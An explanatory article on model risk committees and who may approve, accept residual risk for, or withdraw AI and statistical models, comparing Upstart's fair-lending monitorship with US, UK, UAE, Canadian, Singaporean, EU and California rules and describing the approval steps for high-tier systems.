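# Model risk committees: who may approve an AI system, accept its remaining risk, or take it out of service

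## What is a model risk committee, and what does it decide?

A model risk committee is a group of managers or directors who decide whether their organisation may use a particular model, such as a system that scores loan applications or flags patients at risk. The committee also decides whether to accept the faults that remain after development and testing, and when to take the model out of service. Banks developed the practice, and hospitals, government agencies and AI companies have since adopted versions of it. The committee's name varies, and some organisations give the job to one senior officer instead.

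A dispute at the US lending platform Upstart illustrates the questions a model risk committee faces. Upstart's models estimate how likely an applicant is to default or repay early, and those estimates affect approvals and prices. In December 2020, Upstart agreed with two advocacy groups, the NAACP Legal Defense Fund and the Student Borrower Protection Center, that the law firm Relman Colfax would test its lending model for discrimination. *Fair Lending Monitorship of Upstart Network's Lending Model* (2024), the last of the firm's four public reports, found no evidence that any single input was standing in for race, but it did find that the model approved Black applicants at a significantly lower rate. The firm believed that a different version would probably have narrowed the gap while predicting about as well.

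Relman Colfax and Upstart disagreed about how to test whether a fairer model performed "about as well" as Upstart's existing one. Relman Colfax estimated a plausible range for the existing model's accuracy and counted an alternative as good enough if its accuracy fell within that range. Upstart measured the difference between the two models directly. In an invented example, the existing model scores 80 on some scale of accuracy, give or take 2, and the fairer one scores 79. The fairer model passes Relman Colfax's test because 79 lies between 78 and 82. But when both models score the same borrowers, much of the chance variation cancels out, so the 1-point gap may be known to within 0.3. By Upstart's test, the fairer model would then be measurably worse.

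Upstart argued that its lenders and investors are highly sensitive to accuracy. The monitors replied that a difference can be statistically significant and still too small to matter, and that lenders may rarely or never adopt a fairer model if it has to match the old one exactly. They also conceded that a court might side with Upstart. Upstart declined this recommendation but adopted nearly all the others, and the monitorship ended in March 2024 with the parties at an impasse.

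Somebody at a lender in that position has to make three decisions:

- **Approve for use.** May this version of the model go into service, for this purpose?
- **Accept the residual risk.** Some of the approval gap will remain after everything the lender is willing to do about it. Will someone with authority put their name to running the model anyway?
- **Withdraw.** Should the model come out of service, for a while or for good?

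In practice these decisions overlap. Approving a model nearly always means accepting some fault in it, and a fault that was tolerable one year may not be the next. Committees also have options short of withdrawal. The central bank of the United Arab Emirates (CBUAE) has the committee decide after each validation whether to leave the model unchanged, adjust it temporarily while staff prepare a repair, recalibrate it, replace it, or withdraw it.

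### The basic terms

Suppose a bank uses its own model to make personal loans, and the model estimates an applicant's probability of default from their income, debts and payment history.

This is a *model* under any regulator's definition. For fifteen years, US banks used the definition in *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2011), issued by the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks. It covers any method that applies statistical, economic, financial or mathematical theories to turn data into quantitative estimates. *Model risk management principles for banks*, from the UK's bank supervisor, the Prudential Regulation Authority, uses a wider definition that includes qualitative output, so a system that writes a verbal assessment of a loan file could count. US regulators have since narrowed theirs. The Federal Reserve's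 *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), which replaced the 2011 text, applies only to "complex" quantitative methods. It excludes generative and agentic AI (systems that produce text or images, or that act on their own) on the grounds that these are new and changing fast. Banks have to work out their own controls for those systems.

*Model risk* is the chance of harm from decisions based on a model that is wrong or that people misuse. The bank's model might be wrong because its developers built it on data from years of low unemployment. Or it might be sound for personal loans, but a manager uses it to price loans to small firms. The 2026 definition mentions only financial consequences. Under it, an unfair refusal counts only to the extent that it costs the bank money, so the definition is too narrow for a hospital or a public agency.

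Banks sort their models into *tiers* because they have too many to examine all of them closely. In a survey of 79 model risk leaders for Moody's *The evolving model risk management landscape in banking*, about a fifth of commercial banks reported more than 1,000 models in use. The PRA wants each model rated on materiality and complexity. Materiality means how much money or how many customers depend on the model and how important its purpose is. Complexity can include how hard the model is to interpret. A *high-tier system* is one that gets the strictest review. The bank's loan model is high-tier because it decides most of the bank's consumer lending.

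*Inherent risk* is the risk before anyone applies a safeguard, and *residual risk* is what remains afterwards. Say the bank lends $200 million a year to self-employed people. The model predicts that 4% will go unpaid, but the true figure is 6%, so the bank has an unexpected loss of $4 million a year. If the bank caps this lending at $50 million a year until the developers repair the model, the unexpected loss falls to $1 million a year, which is the residual risk. In practice, nobody knows the true figure in advance, so the committee would consider a range. The Federal Reserve uses "inherent risk" a little differently, to refer to technical features of the model such as its complexity, assumptions and input quality.

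Whether $1 million is tolerable depends on the *risk appetite*, the amount and kind of risk that the board has said the organisation will bear. If the board allows no model to expose the bank to more than $2 million a year of unexpected losses, the committee can approve the model with the cap but not without it. The PRA expects appetite statements to include limits on use, tolerance for errors and measures of how many exceptions the bank allows, as well as loss limits.

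A *risk acceptance* is a recorded decision to go ahead despite a stated residual risk, made by someone with the authority to do so. An *exception* is temporary permission to use a model that has not met a normal requirement. The bank would need one to start lending before the testers had finished. Both let the bank use an imperfect model, but it accepts a risk knowing the fault, while it may grant an exception before it knows what the faults are.

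The testing is called *validation*, in which people who did not build the model examine and criticize it. They check whether the method and data suit the purpose, compare the model's predictions with what later happened, and keep monitoring the model after it goes into service. The bank would discover from the comparison with outcomes that its 4% should have been 6%.

Finding the error is only useful if somebody then changes the model. US regulators therefore use the term *effective challenge* for criticism by people with the expertise, independence and standing to get a model changed. At Upstart, Relman Colfax had the expertise and independence, but it lacked the standing to get the model changed on the question of accuracy.

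If unemployment rises and the model starts underestimating defaults for everyone, the committee can order a *suspension*, which stops the model's use while staff examine the fault. Loan officers then need a *fallback* to use instead, such as an older model, fixed rules or their own judgement. If the developers cannot repair the model, the committee orders its *decommissioning*, or permanent removal. Staff record all of this in the *model inventory*, the bank's list of its models with their owners, tiers, findings and status. The PRA wants decommissioned models kept on the list too, partly because the reasons for retiring one model can help developers improve the next.

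### Who does what

The chain starts with the *model owner*, the person in the business who answers for the model's use and performance. In the example, this might be the head of consumer lending. Owners can propose a model, restrict their own use of it or ask for a new one, but they are a poor choice to approve it. The Federal Reserve and OCC observed that the people who use a model are less likely to question results that favour them, and may take good results as proof that the risk is low. The head of lending, whose bonus may depend on loan volume, is unlikely to object that the model approves too many people.

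Validators write findings, rate how serious each one is, and say whether the model suits its purpose. They need the right to take their findings to people senior to the model's owner. In most arrangements their opinion alone does not stop a model, so the decision goes to the management committee. The committee hears the owner and the validators, and can approve the model, approve it with conditions such as the lending cap, refuse it, or withdraw it later. It can also accept residual risk up to the limit that the board has set.

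US and UK regulators let a bank give these powers to an individual instead of a committee, but the UAE's central bank (CBUAE) requires every institution to have a Model Oversight Committee. This committee must be separate from other risk committees and cover all the institution's models. If the business side and the risk side cannot agree, senior management decides and must give its reasons. Material decisions go to the board.

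The board of directors sits above management and usually acts through its risk committee. The directors set the bank's risk appetite, check whether the bank is keeping within it, and order changes if it is not. According to HSBC's *Internal control*, the board determines the total level and types of risk that the group will take.

Internal auditors check whether the validators really are independent, whether the inventory is complete, and whether anyone is enforcing the limits on use. They do not approve models or repeat the validators' tests. In the example, an auditor would check the loan book to see whether lending to the self-employed had stayed under $50 million. Auditors need to be able to report to the directors without going through the managers they inspect, so HSBC's head of internal audit reports functionally to the chair of the board's audit committee.

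### Board committees and management committees

People use "model risk committee" for bodies at two different levels, and the difference matters a good deal.

A management committee consists of employees, typically the chief risk officer or a deputy, the head of validation, and people from finance, technology and the business lines. They know the models, but they work every day with the colleagues who want those models approved. The CBUAE addresses this by requiring that most members come from outside the business lines, and that all members understand enough of the technical material to contribute. A board committee consists of directors, many or all of whom have no other job at the company. HSBC's *Board committees* describes one whose five members are all independent non-executive directors. Directors like these have less to lose by refusing to approve a model, but they usually know much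 less about it.

Management committees can meet as often as the work demands, and the UAE requires them to meet at least once a quarter. A board risk committee also meets several times a year, but it covers every risk the company runs, from bad loans to cyberattacks, so models take up only part of its agenda.

The board and the management committee also see different papers. A management committee can read the validation report on a single model, with the model's owner in the room to answer questions. The PRA wants boards to receive mostly a summary, covering the significant risks from single models and from all models together, major changes in performance, and how well staff are following the rules. It also expects directors to challenge the results of the most important models, but they can hardly challenge a model that managers have left out of the summary. For this reason, examiners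 from the FDIC, the US deposit insurer, look at whether a bank's policy sets the minimum risk information that a committee or the board must receive, and whether that minimum is enough for proper oversight.

In the running example, the management committee would decide on the lending cap. The board committee would probably learn of the decision a few weeks later from one line in a report, unless the expected loss exceeded the $2 million limit.

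### Where the practice came from

US regulators were writing about model validation by 2000. Their April 2011 guidance also covered ownership, approval, limits on use and the board's duties. "Model risk should be treated like other risks," Mark Levonian, the OCC's senior economist, said in the agency's announcement (OCC, 2011). Banks already had committees to approve large loans and trading limits, so it was natural to handle models the same way.

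Other supervisors followed. The Toronto Centre, which trains financial supervisors, treats texts from the Basel Committee in 2012 and the European Central Bank in 2019 as reference points alongside the American one. According to the Bank of England's *SS1/23* (2023), the UK principles date from May 2023 and took effect a year later. Outside banking, the same job is done by hospital committees that review clinical algorithms, officials who sign off AI systems in government agencies, and bodies inside AI companies, including a safety committee that OpenAI's board set up in 2024.

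### Formal and effective authority

A committee whose charter lets it refuse a model may still be unable to stop that model from running. Its *formal authority* is the power that a charter or policy gives it, while its *effective authority* is the power it can use against the wishes of people who want the model to run. The Federal Reserve and OCC made a similar point in 2011, writing that influence over models comes from explicit authority combined with stature in the organisation and support from higher management.

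The student lender Earnest Operations is an example of how much formal and actual authority can differ. Earnest paid $2.5 million to settle with Massachusetts in July 2025, and it denies the state's allegations. According to the Massachusetts Attorney General's Office's *Assurance of Discontinuance*, Earnest's written policies required a senior credit officer or a credit committee to approve any departure from what its lending model recommended. The state alleges that until 2018, individual underwriters could override the model on both approvals and prices, and the company had no set way of recording these overrides. Another policy required written certification to the compliance officer that each new lending criterion met the fair-lending rules, but the officer never received any. Under the settlement, Earnest must create an algorithmic oversight team with a named chairperson, which gives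 the team at least formal authority.

Upstart's monitor, Relman Colfax, was in nearly the opposite position. It had no power to order anything, but Upstart still changed how it tests for disparities. Upstart adopted the monitor's threshold, which triggers a search for a fairer model when a group's approval rate falls below 90% of the comparison group's. It did not adopt the one recommendation that it thought would make its model less accurate.

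## What powers do regulators expect the committee to have?

Most regulators describe powers that someone in the organisation should hold and let the organisation decide who. The central bank of the United Arab Emirates is an exception because it requires a committee. The texts can be compared on who approves a model, who may accept a known risk or grant an exception, and who can stop the model.

The texts also differ in legal force. Companies must obey a statute such as the EU AI Act, and regulators can fine those that do not. Supervisory guidance is weaker. It describes what a supervisor regards as good practice, and examiners may question a bank that departs from it even if the bank has broken no law. Voluntary standards are weaker still, since a company can ignore them unless a contract or a law refers to them.

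### The US guidance of 2011

The Federal Reserve issued its 2011 guidance as SR 11-7, and the OCC issued the same text as 2011-12. The FDIC adopted it in 2017, according to the OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026).

The Federal Reserve and OCC left each bank to design its own validation and approval process and did not name an approver. They made the model owner responsible for seeing that a model had been through that process. If validators found significant deficiencies, they expected the bank to keep the model out of use, or allow it only under very tight constraints, until the deficiencies were fixed. If the deficiencies were too severe to fix within the model's framework, they expected the bank to reject the model.

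Risk-control staff could grant only temporary exceptions to normal validation, and only with other controls, such as a deadline for finishing the validation and limits on use. In the running example, a bank that started lending before the validators had finished would need an end date for the exception and probably a cap on lending. The inventory was supposed to list any exceptions to policy, so an auditor could find those that were past their deadlines.

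The agencies wrote that "control staff should have the authority to restrict the use of models". In practice, this may have been the most useful sentence in the guidance, because it gave the people who check models power over the people who use them. A validation manager in a dispute with the head of lending could cite it. The agencies also expected validators to have explicit authority to challenge developers.

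The board could delegate running the system to senior management but kept ultimate responsibility. Directors were to ensure that model risk stayed within their tolerance, and to order changes if it did not. They or their delegates were to approve the bank's model policies and review them every year.

The agencies also proposed judging whether validators had any influence by looking for cases in which the bank had changed a model, or how it used one, because of their findings, so a well-written policy would not be enough.

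### The replacement of April 2026

On 17 April 2026 the three agencies replaced the 21-page 2011 guidance with a 12-page version, which the Fed calls SR 26-2. They expect it to matter mostly to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. The OCC also withdrew the model risk booklet in its examiners' handbook and a 1997 bulletin on credit-scoring models.

The new guidance keeps much of the old content. The Federal Reserve and its partners still want validation, monitoring, an inventory and clear responsibilities. They also still want effective challenge, which requires critics to have enough influence "to effect any change". A bank whose validators can never change anything therefore falls short of both the old guidance and the new.

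The agencies kept less of the guidance on powers. In *Banking Regulators Replace Comprehensive Model Risk Management Guidance with Risk-Based Approach* (2026), the consultancy Patomak compared the old and new texts and found that the agencies had removed the explicit expectations of boards, the term "model owner" and the annual review. The new guidance mentions approval only in passing, and again names no approver.

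The agencies no longer tell banks to reject a badly deficient model. When a model performs poorly, they suggest that the bank consider adjusting, recalibrating or redeveloping it, all of which keep the model in some form. The 2026 description of the model inventory also leaves out recently retired models, which the 2011 guidance included along with models in use and in development.

The agencies have loosened the terms for using a model before validation is complete. In 2011 they accepted that a shortage of data or other limitations might prevent a bank from completing validation beforehand. In 2026 they give "an urgent business need" as an example. The bank should then pay closer attention to the model's limitations, inform the people concerned and choose suitable controls, such as limits on use. The agencies no longer ask for the arrangement to be temporary or to have a deadline. This exception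 is broad, because a head of lending will nearly always have a business need for a new model and will often think it urgent.

Regulators have not replaced the clause that gave control staff authority to restrict models. Banks can still give them that authority, and many presumably will, but a manager who wants it can no longer cite the regulators to support the request.

The agencies say that the new guidance contains no enforceable standards and that they will not criticise a bank for departing from it. In a footnote, they add that they may still act on violations of law, or on "unsafe or unsound practices", that stem from poor management of model risk.

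Suppose an examiner finds that the bank in the example has lent to self-employed people for two years without a cap or a finished validation. Under the 2011 guidance, the examiner could ask what the deadline was and why nobody had enforced it. Now the examiner would have to show that the practice was unsafe or illegal. The unexpected loss is $4 million a year, which is small for a bank with $30 billion in assets. Unless the errors also affected, say, one racial group more than others, the examiner would probably have little basis for objecting.

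### The argument over the change

Banks and their advisers had two main complaints about the old guidance. The law firm Davis Polk (2026) wrote that examiners had long treated the guidance as if it had the force of law, and that people widely saw it as too prescriptive while unclear on key points. If that is right, banks were putting effort into satisfying examiners that could have gone into their riskiest models. A rule that requires staff to review every model every year leaves less time for the few that could do serious damage. In 2025, the OCC had already told community banks that its guidance did not require them to validate models annually.

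The complaint about examiners has some support in the regulators' own rules. The OCC already had a rule against using "matters requiring attention", its formal demands for correction, to criticise a bank simply for departing from guidance. The agencies cite such rules as the basis for the no-criticism statement in SR 26-2. The legal status of the guidance therefore changed less than the statement suggests, but the agencies put the rule where every bank and examiner would see it.

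The second complaint was about AI. In ABA Banking Journal's *Banking agencies issue revised risk management model guidance* (2026), Rob Nichols, president of the American Bankers Association, said that the old guidance predated generative AI and that the resulting uncertainty had made it harder for banks to innovate. He welcomed the decision to leave generative and agentic AI out of the revised guidance, and thought it would help community banks in particular.

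The exclusion does not seem to make matters more certain, though. Banks did not know exactly how to apply the old guidance, which was about statistical models, to a chatbot, but since April they have had no text to apply at all. *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered* (2026), an opinion article in American Banker, objects on these grounds that bankers now have to sort out many concerns about AI, especially agents, by themselves. It cites a 978% rise in US lawsuits related to generative AI between 2021 and 2025, but this is weak support because there was hardly any generative AI to sue over in 2021 and the count is not limited to banks.

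FedScoop's *FDIC mulling changes to IT examination program as AI threats grow* reports that Senator Elizabeth Warren, the senior Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee, asked the three agencies to rescind policy updates that curb examiners' enforcement powers. She was concerned that weaker enforcement would leave banks more exposed to cyberattacks.

The best reason to regret the change is that it weakens bank employees who want to restrict a model. Few examiners ever restricted a model themselves, but the guidance let an employee tell a more senior colleague that the regulator expected it. That employee now has to rely on the bank's own policy, which the same colleague may be able to rewrite. Strong committees will lose little, but weak ones will lose more, as will boards that paid attention to model risk mainly because a regulator had told them to. Patomak suggests that firms with material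 model risk may keep their boards involved while others "could adjust those practices".

### Generative AI and agents in US banks

In April the agencies promised to publish a request for information on banks' use of AI "in the near future". The request would invite views from the industry and the public but impose no rules. It was still only planned in June, according to *US bank regulators ramp up scrutiny of AI use at financial companies*, a Reuters report carried by CNA, and it does not appear to have come out by early December 2026. The FDIC did publish a separate request about its IT examinations, which includes a question on how examiners can tell unsafe adoption of technology from properly controlled experiments.

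The OCC went further on its own on 4 November 2026, when it issued Bulletin 2026-54, a framework to help its examiners assess what it calls "Super Intelligence". This is the Trump administration's term for technologies that the agency used to call AI. The framework deals mainly with generative systems and with agents, which can take actions such as moving money.

The OCC wants a bank's controls to match the consequences of failure. It gives the example that a simple rules-based agent with authority to start transactions may be riskier than an advanced model that only helps staff with drafting. Jones Day's *OCC Issues Super Intelligence Supervisory Framework* (2026) describes four illustrative tiers. Tier 1 is for systems that have considerable autonomy and could affect customers or finances. Tier 4 is for tools that people fully control and that expose no customer or financial data.

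That example shows a gap in the April guidance, whose definition of a model excludes fixed rule-based processes with no statistical, economic or financial theory behind them. A bank could therefore leave the payment agent out of its model inventory and still follow SR 26-2. The bank's other controls would determine whether anyone else there examined the agent.

The framework is more specific than the April guidance about the power to stop a system. According to National Law Review's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Banks' Use of "Super Intelligence"* (2026), the OCC distinguishes a human "in the loop", who approves each action before it happens, from a human "on the loop", who watches an independent system and can step in. Both need the expertise, information, time and authority to reject, change or halt what the system does. A reviewer who only clicks a button provides little oversight.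 Greenberg Traurig's *OCC Issues AI Supervisory Framework For Generative And Agentic Systems* (2026) adds that a large volume of approvals or too little time to act can undermine oversight. Suggested safeguards include kill switches, limits on how fast an agent can act, and tested fallback processes.

The OCC also points out that a system may do the wrong thing without a technical fault, which applies to any model. A bank that plans only for outages will be alerted if its payment agent goes offline, but not if the agent sends money to the wrong accounts.

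A reviewer who can halt a system is not a model risk committee, because the reviewer watches one system and may work for the business that profits from it. The control staff described in the 2011 guidance answered for risk across the bank. The framework does touch on bank-wide oversight, and Greenberg Traurig notes that examiners may look at who sets the risk appetite for these systems, who is accountable and what the board is told. But the OCC has created no new requirements, does not expect a separate risk appetite for AI, and says banks need not assess themselves against the framework. The framework also covers only institutions the OCC supervises, which are national banks, federal savings associations and federal branches of foreign banks.

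Examiners at the other agencies have been asking similar questions in private. In June, CNA reported, citing unnamed sources, that OCC and Fed examiners were asking whether banks had kill switches. By October, all three agencies wanted to know how banks could shut down autonomous systems and what kept agents within their authority, according to Reuters' *Banking watchdogs ramp up AI scrutiny as stability fears mount, sources say* (2026). If these reports are right, a large American bank should expect an examiner to ask who can stop its AI agents, even though no published Fed or FDIC guidance requires it to have an answer.

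### Risk acceptance for models that banks buy

Many banks buy models from vendors, who may refuse to explain how the models work. On 10 September 2026 the three agencies and the National Credit Union Administration proposed new guidance on dealing with outside suppliers. National Law Review's *Proposed Interagency Third-Party Risk Management Guidance* (2026) reports that the proposed guidance has four components, including residual risk acceptance. Neither version of the model guidance treated acceptance as a separate step.

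The agencies now state that some risk will remain. The Paypers' *US agencies propose third-party risk guidance* (2026) reports that a bank may accept some residual risk where reducing it is impractical or alternatives are limited. The accepted risk should fit the bank's risk appetite. For example, the bank in the running example might buy its loan model from a dominant vendor that will not reveal how the model treats irregular income. The bank could accept not knowing this if the possible losses stayed within the board's limit.

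This is realistic about small banks, which cannot force a large vendor to do anything. But a committee may record the vendor's refusal and move on without deciding whether the bank can bear the risk. Weak bargaining power explains why the bank has failed to reduce the risk, but it does not make the risk smaller, and the committee could still refuse to buy the model.

Like the model guidance, the proposal is unenforceable. Comments were due by 16 November, but the agencies extended the deadline three days before it passed (Federal Reserve, *Agencies extend comment period for proposed third-party risk management guidance*, 2026).

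### The United Kingdom

In its 2023 statement SS1/23, the Prudential Regulation Authority says that each bank with permission to use its own models to calculate regulatory capital should give a senior manager overall responsibility for its model risk framework. Under the UK's Senior Managers Regime, regulators can take action against individual managers for failures in the areas they are responsible for.

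The senior manager's job includes making sure that validation is independent, challenge is effective, and the bank acts promptly to stay within the board's risk appetite. Committees can do much of the work, but the manager remains accountable. This solves a common problem with committees, where many people approve a model and none of them feels responsible for it. It may also make the manager cautious about models that would do more good than harm, because a failure would hurt the manager's career more than a success would help it.

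The PRA treats exceptions much as the 2011 American guidance does. A bank should define in advance the exceptions it is willing to consider, such as using a model before validation is complete or continuing to use one that keeps performing badly. Exceptions should be temporary and need approval from senior management. Staff should have a way to escalate serious cases as far as the board.

The PRA expects a bank to restrict a model when validators find significant deficiencies or tests show that the model is breaching its performance limits. The bank can put the model under strict controls or forbid its use for particular purposes. In the running example, the bank might keep using the model for salaried applicants and send self-employed applicants to loan officers. The PRA does not specify which body orders the restriction.

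SS1/23 sets expectations, not rules. Its practical force comes from the senior manager's accountability and from the PRA's regular contact with the banks it supervises. Banks are also supposed to assess themselves against the principles every year and share the results with their boards, so a director looking for the bank's shortcomings should have a document to start from.

### The UAE, Canada and Singapore

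The UAE's central bank prescribes the most structure. It requires institutions to have a Model Oversight Committee with the power to approve a model, accept its remaining risk and take it out of service. This makes it clear where each decision belongs, but it also means that a small institution with a dozen simple models must run a committee, while a larger and riskier bank in London could give the same powers to one competent executive.

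Canada's Office of the Superintendent of Financial Institutions (OSFI), which supervises banks and insurers, published the final version of Guideline E-23 in September 2025. The guideline takes effect on 1 May 2027 and covers models, including those built with AI and machine learning, from design through decommissioning. OSFI expects each institution to make clear who owns, develops, reviews and approves its models, but the institution chooses the people or committees. Institutions also have to plan for decommissioning, unlike under the American guidance of 2026.

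The Monetary Authority of Singapore, the country's central bank and financial regulator, published draft guidelines on AI risk in November 2025 and took comments through January 2026. The draft, which covers generative AI and agents, would make boards and senior management responsible for overseeing AI risk and have firms keep an inventory of their AI systems. Firms with material exposure to AI risk would set up a committee with members from several functions. On committees, the draft lies between the UAE, where every institution needs one, and the UK, where none does.

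### The EU AI Act

Outside banking, the broadest binding rules are in the EU AI Act of 2024. Its strictest duties for deployed systems apply to "high-risk" systems, which include AI for assessing individuals' creditworthiness, for recruitment, and for several public services. The Act divides responsibility between the *provider*, which develops a system and puts it on the market, and the *deployer*, which uses it.

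Article 9 requires the provider to reduce risks until it judges the residual risk from each hazard, and from the system as a whole, to be acceptable. The article does not set a numerical threshold for "acceptable" or specify who in the company should make the judgement. A provider could give the decision to a committee, a product manager or its chief executive. But it must run a quality management system that sets out the responsibilities of its managers and staff, so there should be a record of who was assigned the decision.

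The EU AI Act has strict rules on stopping high-risk systems. Under Article 20, a provider that has reason to think its system breaks the Act must immediately correct, withdraw, disable or recall it. Under Article 26, a deployer must suspend use and tell the provider and the authorities if it has reason to think that using the system as instructed may endanger people's health, safety or fundamental rights. Whoever oversees the system day to day must also be able to interrupt it with a stop button or similar control.

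A bank in Dublin might notice that a credit-scoring system it uses from another company refuses nearly all applicants from one ethnic group. Once the bank has reason to believe that the system threatens those applicants' fundamental rights, the law requires it to suspend use. The model risk committee may not accept the risk for another quarter while staff prepare a repair. The committee still decides whether the pattern is real and serious enough to trigger the duty, so one that wants to keep the system has considerable room to avoid suspending it.

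Companies that break these duties face fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. Most high-risk duties were originally due to apply from 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them until, at the latest, December 2027 for uses such as credit scoring and August 2028 for AI inside regulated products such as machinery.

The Act has separate duties for general-purpose models, the large models that can do many tasks. Providers of the most capable ones must assess and reduce "systemic" risks, such as helping someone build a biological weapon. They can show that they comply by following a voluntary code of practice, which the Commission published in July 2025. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it, but Meta refused.

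Signatories to the code commit to setting criteria in advance for when a systemic risk is acceptable, with a safety margin, and to going ahead with a model only if its risks meet them. Otherwise the company has to take measures, which can mean holding back the release, restricting the model or withdrawing it. Signatories also commit to dividing the responsibility. Someone, usually at board level, oversees the process, and senior managers are responsible for particular risks. Another person supports and monitors the work, and should not also be in charge of the research or product development that creates the risk. An internal auditor or similar provides assurance. This is close to the arrangement at a bank, but each company writes its own criteria for acceptable risk. The code is voluntary, but it is backed by binding duties in the Act, under which the Commission can fine providers of these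 models from August 2026.

### California and NIST

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies mainly to companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue that train models using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Each must publish a framework that explains how it assesses catastrophic risk, how it reviews its safeguards when deciding to deploy a model, and what internal governance ensures this happens. It must then follow the framework or face penalties of up to $1 million per violation.

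The legislature did not require companies to have a committee or specify who should be able to refuse a release, so a company can legally publish a framework with no real veto. But if its framework says a safety committee must approve every release, releasing a model without asking the committee breaks state law as well as the company's own policy. This gives companies a reason to follow what they publish, but unfortunately also a reason to publish vague promises. Their frameworks differ in whom they name and what powers they give them.

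NIST, the US standards agency, published its voluntary AI Risk Management Framework in 2023. The framework recommends that organisations have a working way to override, disengage or deactivate an AI system whose results do not match its intended use, and that they assign people to do so. It also recommends that executives take responsibility for decisions about AI risk and that organisations document the risk that remains for users. It does not recommend any particular body for these jobs. Federal agencies must follow firmer rules, which include written waivers for systems that lack a required safeguard.

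The table sets out where each text puts the three powers.

| Text | Who approves? | Who accepts risk or grants exceptions? | Who can stop the model? | Binding? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US guidance, 2011 | Bank chooses | Control staff, temporarily; board keeps the total within its tolerance | Control staff can restrict use | No; withdrawn April 2026 |
| US guidance, 2026 | Bank chooses | Bank chooses; urgent need can justify use before validation | Nobody specified | No |
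| OCC framework for AI, 2026 | Human reviewer, for some actions | Bank, within its existing risk appetite | Reviewer with authority to halt | No; a resource for examiners |
| UK, SS1/23 | Bank chooses; one senior manager answers for the framework | Senior management, temporarily, within the board's appetite | Bank should restrict faulty models | No; supervisory expectation |
| UAE | Model Oversight Committee; board for material decisions | Model Oversight Committee | Model Oversight Committee | Yes |
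| Canada, E-23 | Approver that the institution names | Institution chooses | Institution chooses; must plan for decommissioning | Supervisory guideline, from May 2027 |
| Singapore, 2025 draft | Firm chooses, under board oversight; committee if AI risk is material | Firm chooses | Firm chooses | No; draft guidelines |
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Provider, with an outside assessor in some cases | Provider must judge the residual risk acceptable | Provider must correct or withdraw; deployer must suspend | Yes; Commission proposed delay to 2027 and 2028 |
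| EU code of practice | Signatory, under its own criteria | Signatory, under its own criteria | Signatory | Voluntary, but the Act behind it binds |
| California, SB 53 | Developer, under its published framework | Developer, under its published framework | Developer, under its published framework | Yes |
| NIST framework | Organisation chooses | Executives take responsibility | People whom the organisation assigns | No |

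## How does a high-tier system get approved?

A high-tier system usually goes through seven steps. The owner registers it, someone assigns its tier, the developers gather evidence, and the validators test it. Staff then write a paper for the committee, the committee decides, and technicians release the approved version. Banks, hospitals and public agencies follow much the same order but differ a good deal in who can reject a system.

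### Registration

An unregistered model skips every later step. The PRA holds the owner responsible for entering the model in the inventory. The entry should compare the model's intended use with its actual use and list its limitations and any outstanding repairs. At Duke University's hospitals, according to Duke AI Health's *New Requirements For Algorithms that Involve Patient Care at Duke*, staff must register any algorithm that may affect patient care, including simple formulas that doctors agreed on without machine learning.

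Owners may not think of their system as a model, or may not know that it contains one. According to the Federal Register (2022), the clearing companies owned by the Depository Trust & Clearing Corporation (DTCC), which process US securities trades, deal with the first problem by having model risk staff, rather than owners, decide what counts as a model. These staff also survey the business lines at least once a year for models in use or planned.

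Liao, Adelaine and colleagues (2022) describe the committee at UW Health, a hospital system in Wisconsin, in *Governance of Clinical AI applications to facilitate safe and equitable deployment*. They are confident that the committee hears about tools that staff build in-house, but concede it may miss AI that a vendor has put inside a larger product and does not advertise as an algorithm.

Purchasing and IT staff are best placed to stop an unregistered system because they can refuse to buy it or connect it. For example, under Michigan Medicine's *Clinical Intelligence Committee Charter*, sponsors of an AI tool should get the committee's endorsement before they ask for IT resources, and the IT department consults the committee before it allocates any.

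### Assigning the tier

The tier determines how much scrutiny a model gets, and often who may approve it. Staff set the tier by rating the model's size, purpose and complexity. At the DTCC companies, the materiality score depends on the model's use, its exposure and its place in the model hierarchy, and the complexity score on its structure and the availability and treatment of its data. The bank's loan model would rate high for size, and also for purpose because it determines who gets credit.

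The head of consumer lending would still prefer a lower tier. Validating a high-tier model might take four months and delay a product launch, whereas under the Federal Reserve's 2026 guidance, a bank may do little more with an immaterial model than identify it and watch for changes. Model owners could get a lower tier without lying. They could split the loan model into three, for salaried, self-employed and existing customers, so that each one falls below the size limit. They could describe its output as advice to loan officers, even if the officers follow it nearly every time. Or they could argue that the model is not very dangerous with a lending cap in place.

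A bank-wide inventory helps with the first tactic because it shows which models depend on each other. Comparing intended and actual use helps with the second. The Canadian government has dealt with the third for its own automated decisions. Its *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* uses a score to place each system in one of four impact levels, and carrying out the safeguards required at that level does not lower the level. Only a new assessment with updated information can do that. This is sensible because otherwise an owner could use a safeguard to avoid the review that would check whether it works.

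The main safeguard against owners' motives is to have someone else check the tier. The PRA holds the owner accountable for assigning the right tier, but expects an independent reassessment at each validation. However, the tier also determines how soon and how thoroughly validators examine a model, so a tier that is too low can delay the check that would correct it. The PRA partly addresses this by expecting a periodic review of the whole tiering system. DTCC's arrangement seems safer. Its validation unit rates each model when the model enters the inventory and reviews the rating at least once a year, according to the *Order Approving a Proposed Rule Change* (2020) from the SEC, the US securities regulator.

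Validators can also be too strict, since nobody blames them for it until the queue for review gets long. Google's *Applying Existing AI/ML Model Risk Management Guidance* asks regulators to make clear that using AI does not by itself put a model in a high-risk tier. Google has an interest in this position because it sells AI to banks, but it is right, since a machine learning model that sorts incoming mail needs less review than a simple formula for refusing mortgages.

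### Evidence and validation

Before anyone tests the model, the bank should write down what would count as a pass. Upstart and its monitor never agreed how close in accuracy a fairer model had to be, so the test results could not settle the question. Suppose the bank decides that, in any large group of borrowers, the share of loans that go unpaid may exceed the prediction by at most 1 percentage point. The developers then test the model on loans they held back and on loans from later years than those used to build it. The model predicts that 3% of loans to salaried borrowers will go unpaid, and the true figure is 3.3%, so it passes for that group. It predicts 4% for self-employed borrowers, but the true figure is 6%, so it fails.

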